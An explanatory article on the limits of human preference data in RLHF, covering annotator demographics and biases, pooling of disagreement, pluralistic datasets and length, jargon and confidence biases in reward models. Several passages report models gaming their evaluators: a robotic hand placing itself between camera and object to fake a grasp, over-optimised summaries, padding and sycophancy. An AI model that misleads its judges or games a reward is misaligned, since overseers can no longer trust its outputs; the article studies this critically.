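# Biased judgments, hard-to-judge answers and disputed ownership: the limits of human preference data in RLHF

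## How human comparisons train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their output. For a language model, these judgments are mostly comparisons. An annotator (anyone, paid or unpaid, who judges answers for training) reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict these choices and gives any answer a single score. The language model, called the policy in this setting, is then trained to produce answers that score well.

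RLHF suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) takes as its main reference a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, in which people chose between clips of software agents playing Atari games. Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019, and in 2022 OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT with RLHF.

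What a model learns this way depends on the annotators' choices. Annotators have biases, some answers are too hard for them to judge, and it is unsettled who owns the resulting preference datasets, which consist of prompts, candidate answers and the annotators' choices.

### What an annotator sees

In OpenAI's 2020 project *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, annotators compared summaries of posts from the forum site Reddit. In one post, a 28-year-old man who surfs and snowboards asks whether it is too late to take up gymnastics. One candidate summary conveys his question but misspells "gymnast". Another adds "given I live in San Jose CA", a detail from the post that is irrelevant to his question. An annotator sees both summaries, picks one, and goes on to the next post.

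In many interfaces, annotators also rate how strong their preference is. On the 5-point scale Lambert describes in *Preference Data*, 1 means answer A is much better, 3 is a tie and 5 means answer B is much better. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an 8-point scale, with 1 to 4 favouring A and 5 to 8 favouring B. A scale with an even number of points has no midpoint, so annotators cannot declare a tie.

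Before training, developers usually discard most of this detail and label one answer "chosen" and the other "rejected", so a confident 1 and a hesitant 4 on the 8-point scale become identical records. Some variants of the training formula keep a margin for the strength of the preference. According to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, customers who tune Gemini models also supply only a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred one. Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

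Annotators are asked to compare answers rather than write example answers because judging is usually easier than writing. Someone who would struggle to write a tight summary can often tell which of two is tighter. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the method's weaknesses, lists this as one of its advantages. The survey adds that comparing answers takes less mental effort than scoring a single one, and that people calibrate their scores differently. Judging has less of an advantage over writing when spotting a flaw takes as much expertise as avoiding it.

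Annotators may also answer a slightly different question from the one the developers had in mind. For *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI collected 60,000 human labels for summarisation and asked the labellers only to ensure accuracy. The labellers favoured summaries that copied whole sentences from the source, a safe way to be accurate, and the model learned to copy.

### From choices to scores

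A reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. To connect such numbers with choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one answer:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% probability that A is preferred. If A scores 1 point higher, the probability is 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, 88%. Conversely, a 60% preference for A corresponds to a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding 100 to every score changes none of them, and there is no threshold above which an answer counts as good.

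Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to lower, is

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by 1, and 1.31 when it trails by 1. Training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, and makes the largest adjustments when the reward model scored the rejected answer higher.

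Suppose 100 annotators compare the same pair and 60 of them pick A. No gap fits all 100 choices, but the average loss is lowest where σ(gap) equals 0.6, so the reward model learns a gap of 0.41. It would learn the same gap whether all 100 people were torn or 60 firmly preferred A and 40 firmly preferred B. Casper and colleagues object that current techniques treat differences between annotators as noise, and that the majority wins where groups want different things. They show that disagreement is common, citing agreement rates of 63% to 77% in three early projects, some between annotators and some between annotators and researchers. For comparison, two annotators choosing independently on a pair with a gap of 1 would agree about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²).

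Discarding the strength of a preference can reverse a ranking. In an example from the same survey, an evaluator always rates answers of type A as worth 1. The evaluator rates answers of type B as worth 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the other 60%, where they overlook what is good in the answer. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so its Bradley–Terry score is 0.41 higher than B's, although B's average rating is 4 and A's is 1.

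An older doubt is whether a single number can represent a preference at all. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023), the procedure assumes that preferences exist, that all of them can be measured, and that a higher score corresponds to better behaviour. A minority of economists reject the second assumption, arguing that people also have preferences about their own preferences and about other people's. A reward model can still predict choices fairly well, and Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation. The doubt applies to the next step, in which the language model is trained to increase the predicted score.

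### Training the policy

The policy generates answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person reads these answers during the run, which makes the method affordable. OpenAI ran one million of these rounds in its summarisation project, each with one summary and one score.

The policy starts as a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text from the web and tends to ramble. In an example from Lambert, a pretrained model asked to complete a sentence about the US president in 2006 names George W. Bush, then drifts on to plant breeders' rights. Developers therefore first train the model on examples of questions with good answers. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 of these for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for this process. It then used comparisons on 33,000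 prompts to train the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

That starting model reappears in the training objective. The policy is to maximise, on average over prompts x and its own answers y,

r(x, y) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the reward model's score. In the second, π is the policy, π_ref is the starting model, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away, so a lower β means more optimisation pressure (a stronger push towards high scores).

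The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those the annotators compared. OpenAI tested this by training policies with different amounts of optimisation and asking annotators to judge the results. The summaries improved until their predicted reward reached about the 99th percentile of the human-written reference summaries, then got worse with further optimisation. One over-optimised summary describes the would-be gymnast as a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" the hobby, and ends with abuse. It scored well with the reward model, though no annotator would have picked it. Optimisation can also turn a slight bias in the comparisons into a marked habit of the finished model.

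### What developers mix in now

By 2026, human comparisons are one of several sources of training signal. Another is AI feedback, in which a language model compares or grades answers in place of a person, sometimes using a rubric (a written list of criteria for the answer). A third is the verifiable reward, which comes from a check such as a unit test or a proof checker, without a person judging each answer.

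Published recipes show a shift from preference data toward verifiable rewards. Tülu 3, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, used about a million example answers and a similar number of preference pairs, but only about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek first trained R1, the Chinese reasoning model that made verifiable rewards popular, on checkable problems at large scale, and added reward models for general preferences in the final stage. Several 2026 recipes go further and train separate specialist models, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4, before merging their skills into one model.

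Price explains part of the change. Lambert puts the cost of a human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and that of an AI judgment at less than a cent. The textbook's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has low bias, while AI feedback is consistent but has high bias. The bias in human data can only be low relative to AI feedback, since Lambert also warns that annotators can be swayed by an answer's opening words, its length and flattery. But the rule does reflect that many annotators err in somewhat different directions, while a single AI grader keeps repeating the same error.

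The largest developers disclose what kinds of data they use but little about how much. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 system card*, from July 2026, reports that the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. A summary of Gemini's training data written for EU regulation (Google, 2026) lists instruction-tuning data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data, as does Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. OpenAI's wording is broader. Its *GPT-5.6* system card mentions information that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate", and its *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* puts human-generated text and synthetic data in one mixture of more than 10 trillion tokens (word fragments).

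These descriptions show that human preferences still enter the training of Claude and Gemini, but not how many comparisons are used or how much of the signal comes from people. Lambert regards the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models as unknown, and reports that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. Leading laboratories disclose little because they treat such data as a competitive advantage, so outsiders have to study annotators through older public datasets, experiments, and the occasional failure that a company explains.

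### Which problems better RLHF could fix

Casper and colleagues divide RLHF's problems into tractable and fundamental ones. Developers could reasonably address a tractable problem within RLHF by improving their methodology. A fundamental problem is serious enough that overcoming it would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF, though developers can still reduce it or compensate for it with other safeguards.

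The survey classifies annotator bias as a tractable problem, since developers choose and train their annotators and could do both better. In early projects, the mix of annotators differed from the general population. The survey classifies hard-to-judge tasks as a fundamental problem, along with the related danger that a policy learns to mislead its judges. It argues that human cognitive capacity is limited and that better recruitment can't change this. It cites an experiment in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

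In one robotics case, annotators watched two-dimensional renderings of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because from that angle annotators could not distinguish this from a real grasp. Casper and colleagues class this problem as tractable, since a developer can show annotators the missing information. A task is hard when annotators have all the information they need and still judge badly.

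The line between tractable and fundamental problems is not sharp, as the survey acknowledges. Careless mistakes count as tractable, although nobody can eliminate them. Bias looks less tractable when it overlaps with disagreement. A developer can recruit different annotators, but if two groups want different answers, no choice of annotators yields a neutral score. The survey treats such disagreement as a separate, fundamental problem, which an appendix describes as a limitation of AI alignment generally rather than of RLHF in particular. For tasks that are hard to judge, the classification depends largely on what still counts as RLHF. A person who compares two answers with the help of an AI critic's notes is still making a comparison, and may be able to judge answers that they could not judge alone.

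This scheme covers the feedback, the reward model and the policy, but not ownership, which affects who may use a set of comparisons, whatever their quality. Comparisons work best on answers from the model being trained or a closely related one, so they become less useful as models change. Even so, a preference dataset can still be useful to developers other than the one who paid for it. The annotators, the data vendor that recruited them, the buyer and the company whose model generated the answers may each have an interest in what happens to it. Lambert notes that vendors' default contract terms often forbid the buyer from releasing the data openly.

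## Who did the comparing: InstructGPT, Claude's first dataset and Community Alignment

OpenAI and Anthropic both described their annotators in papers from the spring of 2022. The companies recruited differently, and neither group of annotators was representative of the public.

### The annotators of 2022

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers by quality, and OpenAI set a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with its researchers. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts and named the cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI asked about cultural groups because it could not legally hire by demographic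 group.

A test like this favours people who already judge as the researchers do, though the screening may have mattered less than expected. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors without screening them. These annotators preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of its predecessor, GPT-3, about as often as the screened annotators did, and they agreed with each other more often (77.3% of the time, against 72.6% for the screened group).

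The researchers had more direct influence through their instructions. They told annotators to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when collecting training data, but reversed the order for the final evaluations. They also settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were aligning the model to the preferences of the annotators, themselves and the customers who supplied most of the prompts.

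Anthropic was less strict. It collected the HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") dataset for the assistants that preceded Claude, recruiting US workers on Amazon's task marketplace Mechanical Turk and some others on Upwork. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the early data. Anthropic read these workers' conversations and kept working with those who wrote well. Annotators chatted with a model and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two answers or, when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. Anthropic largely left them to decide what "helpful", "honest" and "harmful" meant.

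Anthropic did not filter annotators by agreement, and later found that they agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues call this poor, but they also give a reason not to filter by agreement. When annotators reviewed each other's conversations, those who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, so a filter would have penalised them for asking harder questions.

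Both companies surveyed their annotators anonymously. Anthropic's "select" workers received its priority tasks, while the general workers mostly tried to provoke harmful answers.

| | InstructGPT | HH-RLHF, general | HH-RLHF, select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey replies | 19 | 115 | 28 |
| Under 35 | 74% | 25% | 46% |
| 65 or over | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| White | 32% | 82% | 68% |
| University degree | 89% | 64% | 71% |

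Of OpenAI's respondents, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The survey was so small that 22% is about four people. Two years earlier, OpenAI's annotators for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) were more likely to be white and American, so a company's annotator workforce can change a good deal between projects. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of how developers set their models' values, found no further information on annotators for GPT-4 and OpenAI's later work.

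### Political opinions after tuning

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. It compared the probability each model gave each option with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The similarity score is 1 for a perfect match, and it falls less when answers differ by a neighbouring option ("a fair amount" instead of "a great deal") than by a distant one.

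OpenAI's davinci, which had no training on human feedback, scored 0.772 with very conservative respondents and 0.774 with liberals, and matched moderates best. text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, scored 0.661 and 0.721. It matched liberals better than very conservative respondents, but matched both groups less well than davinci did. On most questions it put more than 99% of the probability on a single option, including approval of Joe Biden, whereas real liberals disagree among themselves. AI21's tuned model showed no comparable shift, scoring 0.778 with very conservative respondents and 0.788 with liberals.

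Santurkar and colleagues decline to infer why OpenAI's tuned models came to match Americans who were liberal, well educated and well off, because OpenAI has not disclosed the annotators and data behind its production models. The annotators are one possible cause, since InstructGPT's were young and mostly had degrees. But OpenAI's published figures on them do not cover politics, income or religion, and few of those who answered its survey were American, so nobody can say where they would stand on a US political scale. The instructions, the prompts and the example answers used in tuning are other possible causes.

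Such matches can be misleading. InstructGPT's survey had no respondents over 65, and the tuned models represented that age group poorly, but so did the untuned models, which no annotator had influenced. Identifying the cause would take an experiment that changed only the annotators and kept the model, prompts and instructions fixed.

Later work makes the suspicion plausible without confirming it. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025), researchers tuned two small open models on left-wing or right-wing positions. The models' opinions moved in the intended direction, though almost all stayed left of centre. Tuning data can therefore shift a model's politics, but these researchers chose the data for that purpose. The lean has persisted in newer systems. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), a role-play test, seven of eight models averaged between 19 and 39 on a scale from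 −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). The exception, Grok, averaged −7.8, which was not significantly different from zero. A test of finished models cannot show which stage of training produced the lean.

### What happens when groups disagree

Whatever moved those models, pooling choices from people with different views has effects that anyone can calculate. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, and each person picks their favourite 95% of the time, since people do sometimes contradict themselves. The pooled share for A is

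0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59

which gives a score gap of ln(0.59/0.41), or about 0.36. Trained on the majority alone, the reward model would learn a gap of 2.94 in favour of A. Trained on the minority alone, it would learn the same gap in favour of B. As with the 60–40 split in the previous section, the pooled gap is the same as for a nearly indifferent population, here one in which everyone picks A 59% of the time.

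The agreement rate does not distinguish the two populations either, because two annotators drawn at random agree on this pair about 52% of the time in both. Asking the same person twice does, because someone with a firm view repeats their choice about 90% of the time and someone near indifference about 52%. A developer therefore needs to know who made each choice, and to have several choices from each person or several people on each prompt. Most InstructGPT comparisons had a single annotator, to save money.

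Training then turns the small lead into a large one. At the optimum of the objective from the previous section, the policy's probability of giving an answer is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β). If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the odds of A over B become exp(0.36/β). With β = 1, the policy gives A 59% of the time, the same as its share of the pooled choices. With β = 0.1, it gives A about 97% of the time. OpenAI used β = 0.02 for InstructGPT, for which the formula gives odds of tens of millions to one. Real training stops short of the optimum, but strong optimisation still produces the majority's answer nearly every time, so the other 40% almost never get the one they prefer. They get it more often if their prompts are recognisably different, because the reward model scores each answer together with its prompt.

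Some disagreement goes away when developers ask a narrower question. *Safe RLHF* (2023) found that annotators agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Part of the disagreement was evidently about how to weigh the two qualities, but annotators still differed on roughly a third of the separate judgments.

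### What social choice theory implies

When two groups prefer opposite answers, no single answer can please everybody. With three or more answers, majority preferences can also run in a circle. For example, three equally large groups might rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of single scores can reproduce these preferences. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50% split on every pair, so the reward model reflects none of the three majorities.

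The economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 generalises the difficulty. It concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. No such rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- If everyone ranks A above B, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how individuals order A and B.
- No single person dictates the result.

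Combining annotators' preferences can still be worthwhile. Every voting system that ranks three or more candidates from voters' rankings breaks one of the conditions for some set of votes, and people still find some systems better than others. The theorem covers only rankings, so a rule that uses the strength of preferences can escape it, provided that one person's "much better" means the same as another's, which is hard to check. The theorem also does not apply to a choice between two answers, or to a system that gives different people different answers.

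So the theorem rules out a perfect method, but it does not imply that the 60% should get everything in the pooling example. That result comes from counting every choice equally and then optimising hard. Ouyang and colleagues suggest instead giving more weight to annotators from a minority group when the text mainly affects that group.

### PRISM: 1,500 people and 21 models

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links every rating to a pseudonymous profile of the participant who gave it, to show who prefers what. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries and include samples meant to match the UK and US censuses. They wrote their own prompts, and the researchers encouraged them to raise values and controversial subjects. Up to four models replied to each opening prompt, and participants rated the replies on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", without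 guidelines on what makes a good answer.

The ranking of the 21 models depended on who rated them and what they had asked about. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, and Mistral 7B, a small open model, rose seven places among Africans. The open model Zephyr 7B did well on controversial topics and badly in unguided conversations, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Some of the regional differences may be due to chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that even samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings. But participants preferred different answers even when their prompts were nearly identical, as when seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked some version of "Does God exist?"

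Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting one group choose a model for everyone. Models chosen using the ratings of 100 white Americans appeared to suit the population as a whole at least as well as models chosen using those of a representative sample of 100, but they left non-white participants worse off. An average over all users would have hidden that loss. Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's top choice when shown with three others picked at random.

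PRISM is broader than the 2022 datasets, but it is still far from representative of humanity. All participants spoke English and worked on the same online research platform, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

### Community Alignment: a wider choice of answers

Widening the pool of annotators reveals little more about people's preferences if the answers they compare are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model offers only secular replies, annotators' choices cannot show this preference, whoever the annotators are.

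Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested how common the problem is. They first surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday prompts, participants chose among the default answer from Meta's Llama model and three answers the researchers had selected to represent different values. In most sets, the answers varied along one of two scales from cross-national values research. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on self-expression.

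People within each country differed widely, but the overall pattern was similar from country to country. The researchers suggest this is because the prompts were mundane. The scales come from questions about God, abortion and national pride, which most people don't have in mind when they ask a chatbot for travel tips.

The survey supports these findings less firmly than its size suggests. The main analysis leaves out every case in which a participant chose the default answer, which Americans did 61% of the time and Indians 35%. This difference between countries is sizeable, though it may reflect style or translation as much as values. With those cases left out, a typical American's position on each scale rests on about three choices, so some of the apparent variety between individuals must be chance.

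The models varied much less. When 21 of them answered the same prompts in English, nearly all came out as secular and oriented towards self-expression, a position that matched only 41% of people's scores. Drawing more samples from a model did not help much. On average, sets of four sampled answers contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, and at least one security-minded answer 30% of the time. Asking the model to write all four answers together and make them represent diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

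This also changed what a model could learn. The researchers took PRISM's prompts and had GPT-4o, standing in for annotators, always pick the answer closest to a given value. Tuning a Llama model on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, barely moved it towards that value. When the answers were varied ones from a single model, the tuned version beat the untuned one in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o also judged the outcome, so the test shows what a model can learn from such data, but not whether people would like the result.

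Meta's dataset, Community Alignment, puts the idea into practice. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries, and two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators choose the best of four answers, three of which are deliberately varied in the opening turn. Each choice shows which answer the annotator preferred, but not how they would rank the other three. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts, and the dataset records who made each choice, as PRISM does and HH-RLHF does not. Researchers can use this information to tell whether a population is divided or indifferent.

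### One standard, several views or personal models

Even with better data, a developer still has to decide what to do when people disagree. A single standard makes most sense where people want much the same thing. PRISM's participants gave factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. When asked whether a model should reflect their own values, they averaged 54, with answers spread across the scale, so any single standard on that question would overrule many people.

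One remedy is to let the model adapt to each user or group. Telling the model about the user is not enough, at least in older systems. When Santurkar and colleagues prompted models to answer as members of a particular group, the match improved modestly but the gaps between groups remained. Personalisation can also conflict with what other people want. Kirk and colleagues point out that some participants want a model that takes their side in political arguments, while others want neutrality. Santurkar and colleagues also warn of echo chambers.

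There is evidence that personalisation can also harm the user it is meant to help. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a profile of the user just before a question. The models became 6.97 percentage points more likely to endorse a claim they should have corrected. It makes sense to word condolences differently depending on a user's religion, but the user's religion doesn't affect whether a factual claim is true.

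For contested questions, a developer can also train the model to set out several positions in one answer. In the pooling example, this would add an answer C that explains both views. Many people in both groups might accept C as their second choice, but annotators can only express that if C is among the answers they see. C would also do little for someone who wants a decision or a prayer. Developers should keep one standard for facts and for harm to others, and allow variety in advice, tone and matters of faith. People will still disagree about which questions need a single standard, and a developer that decides this should say whom it consulted.

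## Length, confidence and format: style biases in preference data

Annotators who disagree about religion or politics may still share a bias toward long, confident and neatly formatted answers. When a developer pools their comparisons, opposing opinions partly cancel out but this shared bias does not. Hiring more annotators with the same bias only reinforces it in the reward model.

### How a style gets into the score

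A reward model learns whatever helps it predict the recorded choices. Suppose that answers containing an important extra step usually win, and that these answers also tend to be longer. The reward model can then predict the choices about equally well by recognising the step or by favouring length, and length is much easier to detect. If it learns to favour length, the policy can raise its score by writing more without adding the step.

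Even a slight imbalance in the data can teach the reward model to favour length. If the longer answer wins 55% of the time and the reward model can tell the answers apart only by length, it learns to score the longer one higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. This lead hardly affects the reward model's accuracy, but it applies to every prompt, and strong optimisation enlarges it just as it enlarged the majority's small lead in the previous section.

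Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset has a small imbalance of this kind. Oprea and Bâra (2026) calculated in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that its chosen answers are on average 16 characters, or about three words, longer than the rejected ones, and that most pairs differ little in length. Yet *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a strong correlation between length and score across 4,000 answers in a reward model trained on this dataset. Some of that correlation may be harmless, since a correlation across many prompts does not show how much higher a longer answer to the same prompt would score.

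### Early findings on length and assertiveness

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues found that chosen answers in preference datasets tended to be longer than rejected ones, and that policies trained with RLHF learned to write longer answers. When they balanced one dataset so that length no longer predicted which answer was chosen, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. Length apparently accounted for most of what the reward model had learned from that dataset. The size of the effect is uncertain, however, because accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points when a later team applied the same correction to the same data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and later attempts to correct the bias.

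Other datasets skew more clearly towards longer answers than HH-RLHF does. In a 2025 experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, a language model told to favour length matched 57.1% of the human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, and 57.7% of the choices in PRISM.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo generated answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Annotators preferred the more assertive answers and were less likely to notice factual errors in them. The paper also found preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive, but this came from comparing models that also differed in other ways.

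Replacing comparisons with rubrics does not necessarily remove the bias towards longer answers. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which 90.2% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that reward an answer for including something. Longer answers met more of these criteria, and the policy's answers grew longer during training.

### Changing one feature at a time

Ordinary preference data cannot show whether a reward model favours length itself or the content that comes with it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses pairs of answers designed to differ in only one feature. The five features tested are length, list formatting, technical jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness (many broad statements in place of a few specific ones).

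For each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 questions. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to add more of the feature, and rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites instead of using the original, so that both versions carried similar traces of rewriting. In one example, a sentence about exercise, blood pressure and body weight becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For vagueness, where the questions were about language research, the researchers judged the pairs themselves.

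Four open reward models scored the same pairs and contradicted the human majority 39.4% of the time on average. The results differed a great deal between features:

- **Lists:** The reward models preferred the list in 89.5% of pairs. People preferred it about as often, and the two sides conflicted in only about 15% of pairs.
- **Length:** The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, and people in 33.7%.
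- **Jargon:** The reward models preferred the technical version in 47.5% of pairs, and people in 20.9%. They conflicted in more than half.

For jargon, two judges choosing independently at those rates would conflict in about 49% of pairs, so the reward models' scores contained no useful information about which technical answers people would accept. Reward models and people favoured flattering answers at similar rates, but often on different questions, so they conflicted in about 41% of pairs.

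Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the cause in 2,500 comparisons from the collection used to train all four reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. Jargon fits the mechanism well. It has a slight lead in the training data, and the reward models choose it more than twice as often as people do, although people dislike it when little else differs.

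A simple imbalance in the training data cannot fully explain the reward models' bias toward longer answers. The correlation between length and the chosen answer was about the same in the training data as in the rewritten pairs, where people mostly preferred the shorter version. The paper also treats the training labels as human choices, although the collection combines several datasets and some of their labels may come from AI models.

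The tests covered only single questions in English. With 100 pairs per feature, each human percentage could be off by nearly ten points. The length figure reflects reactions to padding, since GPT-4o was instructed to make the answer longer and change nothing else. It does not show that people dislike long answers with more content.

To correct this, the researchers added training pairs in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to contain the unwanted feature. This lowered the average rate of conflict from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly by reducing the preference for jargon and vagueness. For lists, where the reward models had already matched people, conflict rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. That rise could be due to chance, but penalising something people like would be expected to increase conflict.

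### How correcting one bias can strengthen another

A simpler remedy is to subtract points for each token in a response. Lamparth and colleagues tried this while training a small Llama model with an open reward model. They compared no penalty, a medium penalty of 4 points per 100 tokens and a strong penalty of 8, with four training runs for each. They tested the models on TriviaQA, which has factual questions without answer options, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. For TriviaQA, the models also had to state how confident they were in each answer.

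| | Before training | No penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. But the model also became more confident while getting more of the factual questions wrong, and its confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty had none of these effects.

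Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. When a correction reduces the reward for one feature, optimisation shifts to another that still raises the score. Their explanation starts with hedges, which add words. Earlier studies also found that reward models can score a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one. Dropping hedges can therefore raise the score of a policy trained to be brief in two ways, by making its answers shorter and more confident.

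The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. Stated confidence rose by only 4 percentage points while accuracy fell by 15 points, and dropping qualifications would not by itself make a model lose factual knowledge. The researchers did not test whether the policy's score had come to depend more on confidence. They also used only one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. The experiment does show that a length penalty can do serious damage that a multiple-choice exam does not detect.

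The length penalty did not significantly change sycophancy, which the researchers measured by how often the model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. Penalising length might still increase sycophancy in other settings. In 14,375 answers from eight models to people describing personal conflicts, those endorsing the user's conduct were about 125 characters shorter than the others. This is only a correlation, but a push for brevity might favour such answers.

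Developers can easily miss such side effects because they usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method that estimates how scores rise with length and subtracts that trend. Across all prompts, the method reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But a policy learns from differences between answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Some reward models now favoured shorter answers. When one of these was used to choose the best of 64 answers to school mathematics problems, the share of correct solutions was 3.6 percentage points lower than before the correction.

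The paper also proves that a tester cannot reliably tell from scores on a fixed set of answers whether a correction succeeded, moved the bias elsewhere or went too far, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The outcome depends on what the policy goes on to write, which depends partly on its starting model. A developer therefore has to examine answers from the newly trained policy and measure features other than the one the correction targeted. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with enough evidence of this kind.

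### Estimating each annotator's bias

Another approach is to estimate how far a feature sways the annotators and remove that influence during training. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, do this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to the procedure described so far. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry formula to train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. BA-DPO adds a term for each annotator k:

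P(k prefers A) = σ(r_A − r_B + θ_k(δ_A − δ_B))

Here δ is 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 otherwise, and θ_k measures how strongly the feature attracts annotator k. Suppose θ_k is 0.8 for length. Given two equally good answers, this annotator would pick the long one 69% of the time. A win for the long answer therefore counts as weaker evidence of quality in training, and a win for the short answer counts as stronger evidence.

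The researchers tested the method on MultiPref, a public dataset that records which of 227 annotators made each judgment. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer answer won about 73% of the time. Ordinary DPO made a small model's answers 96 tokens longer, or about a third, and BA-DPO removed about half of that increase. An existing length correction removed more, but left the model preferring the shorter answer too often by the annotators' standards.

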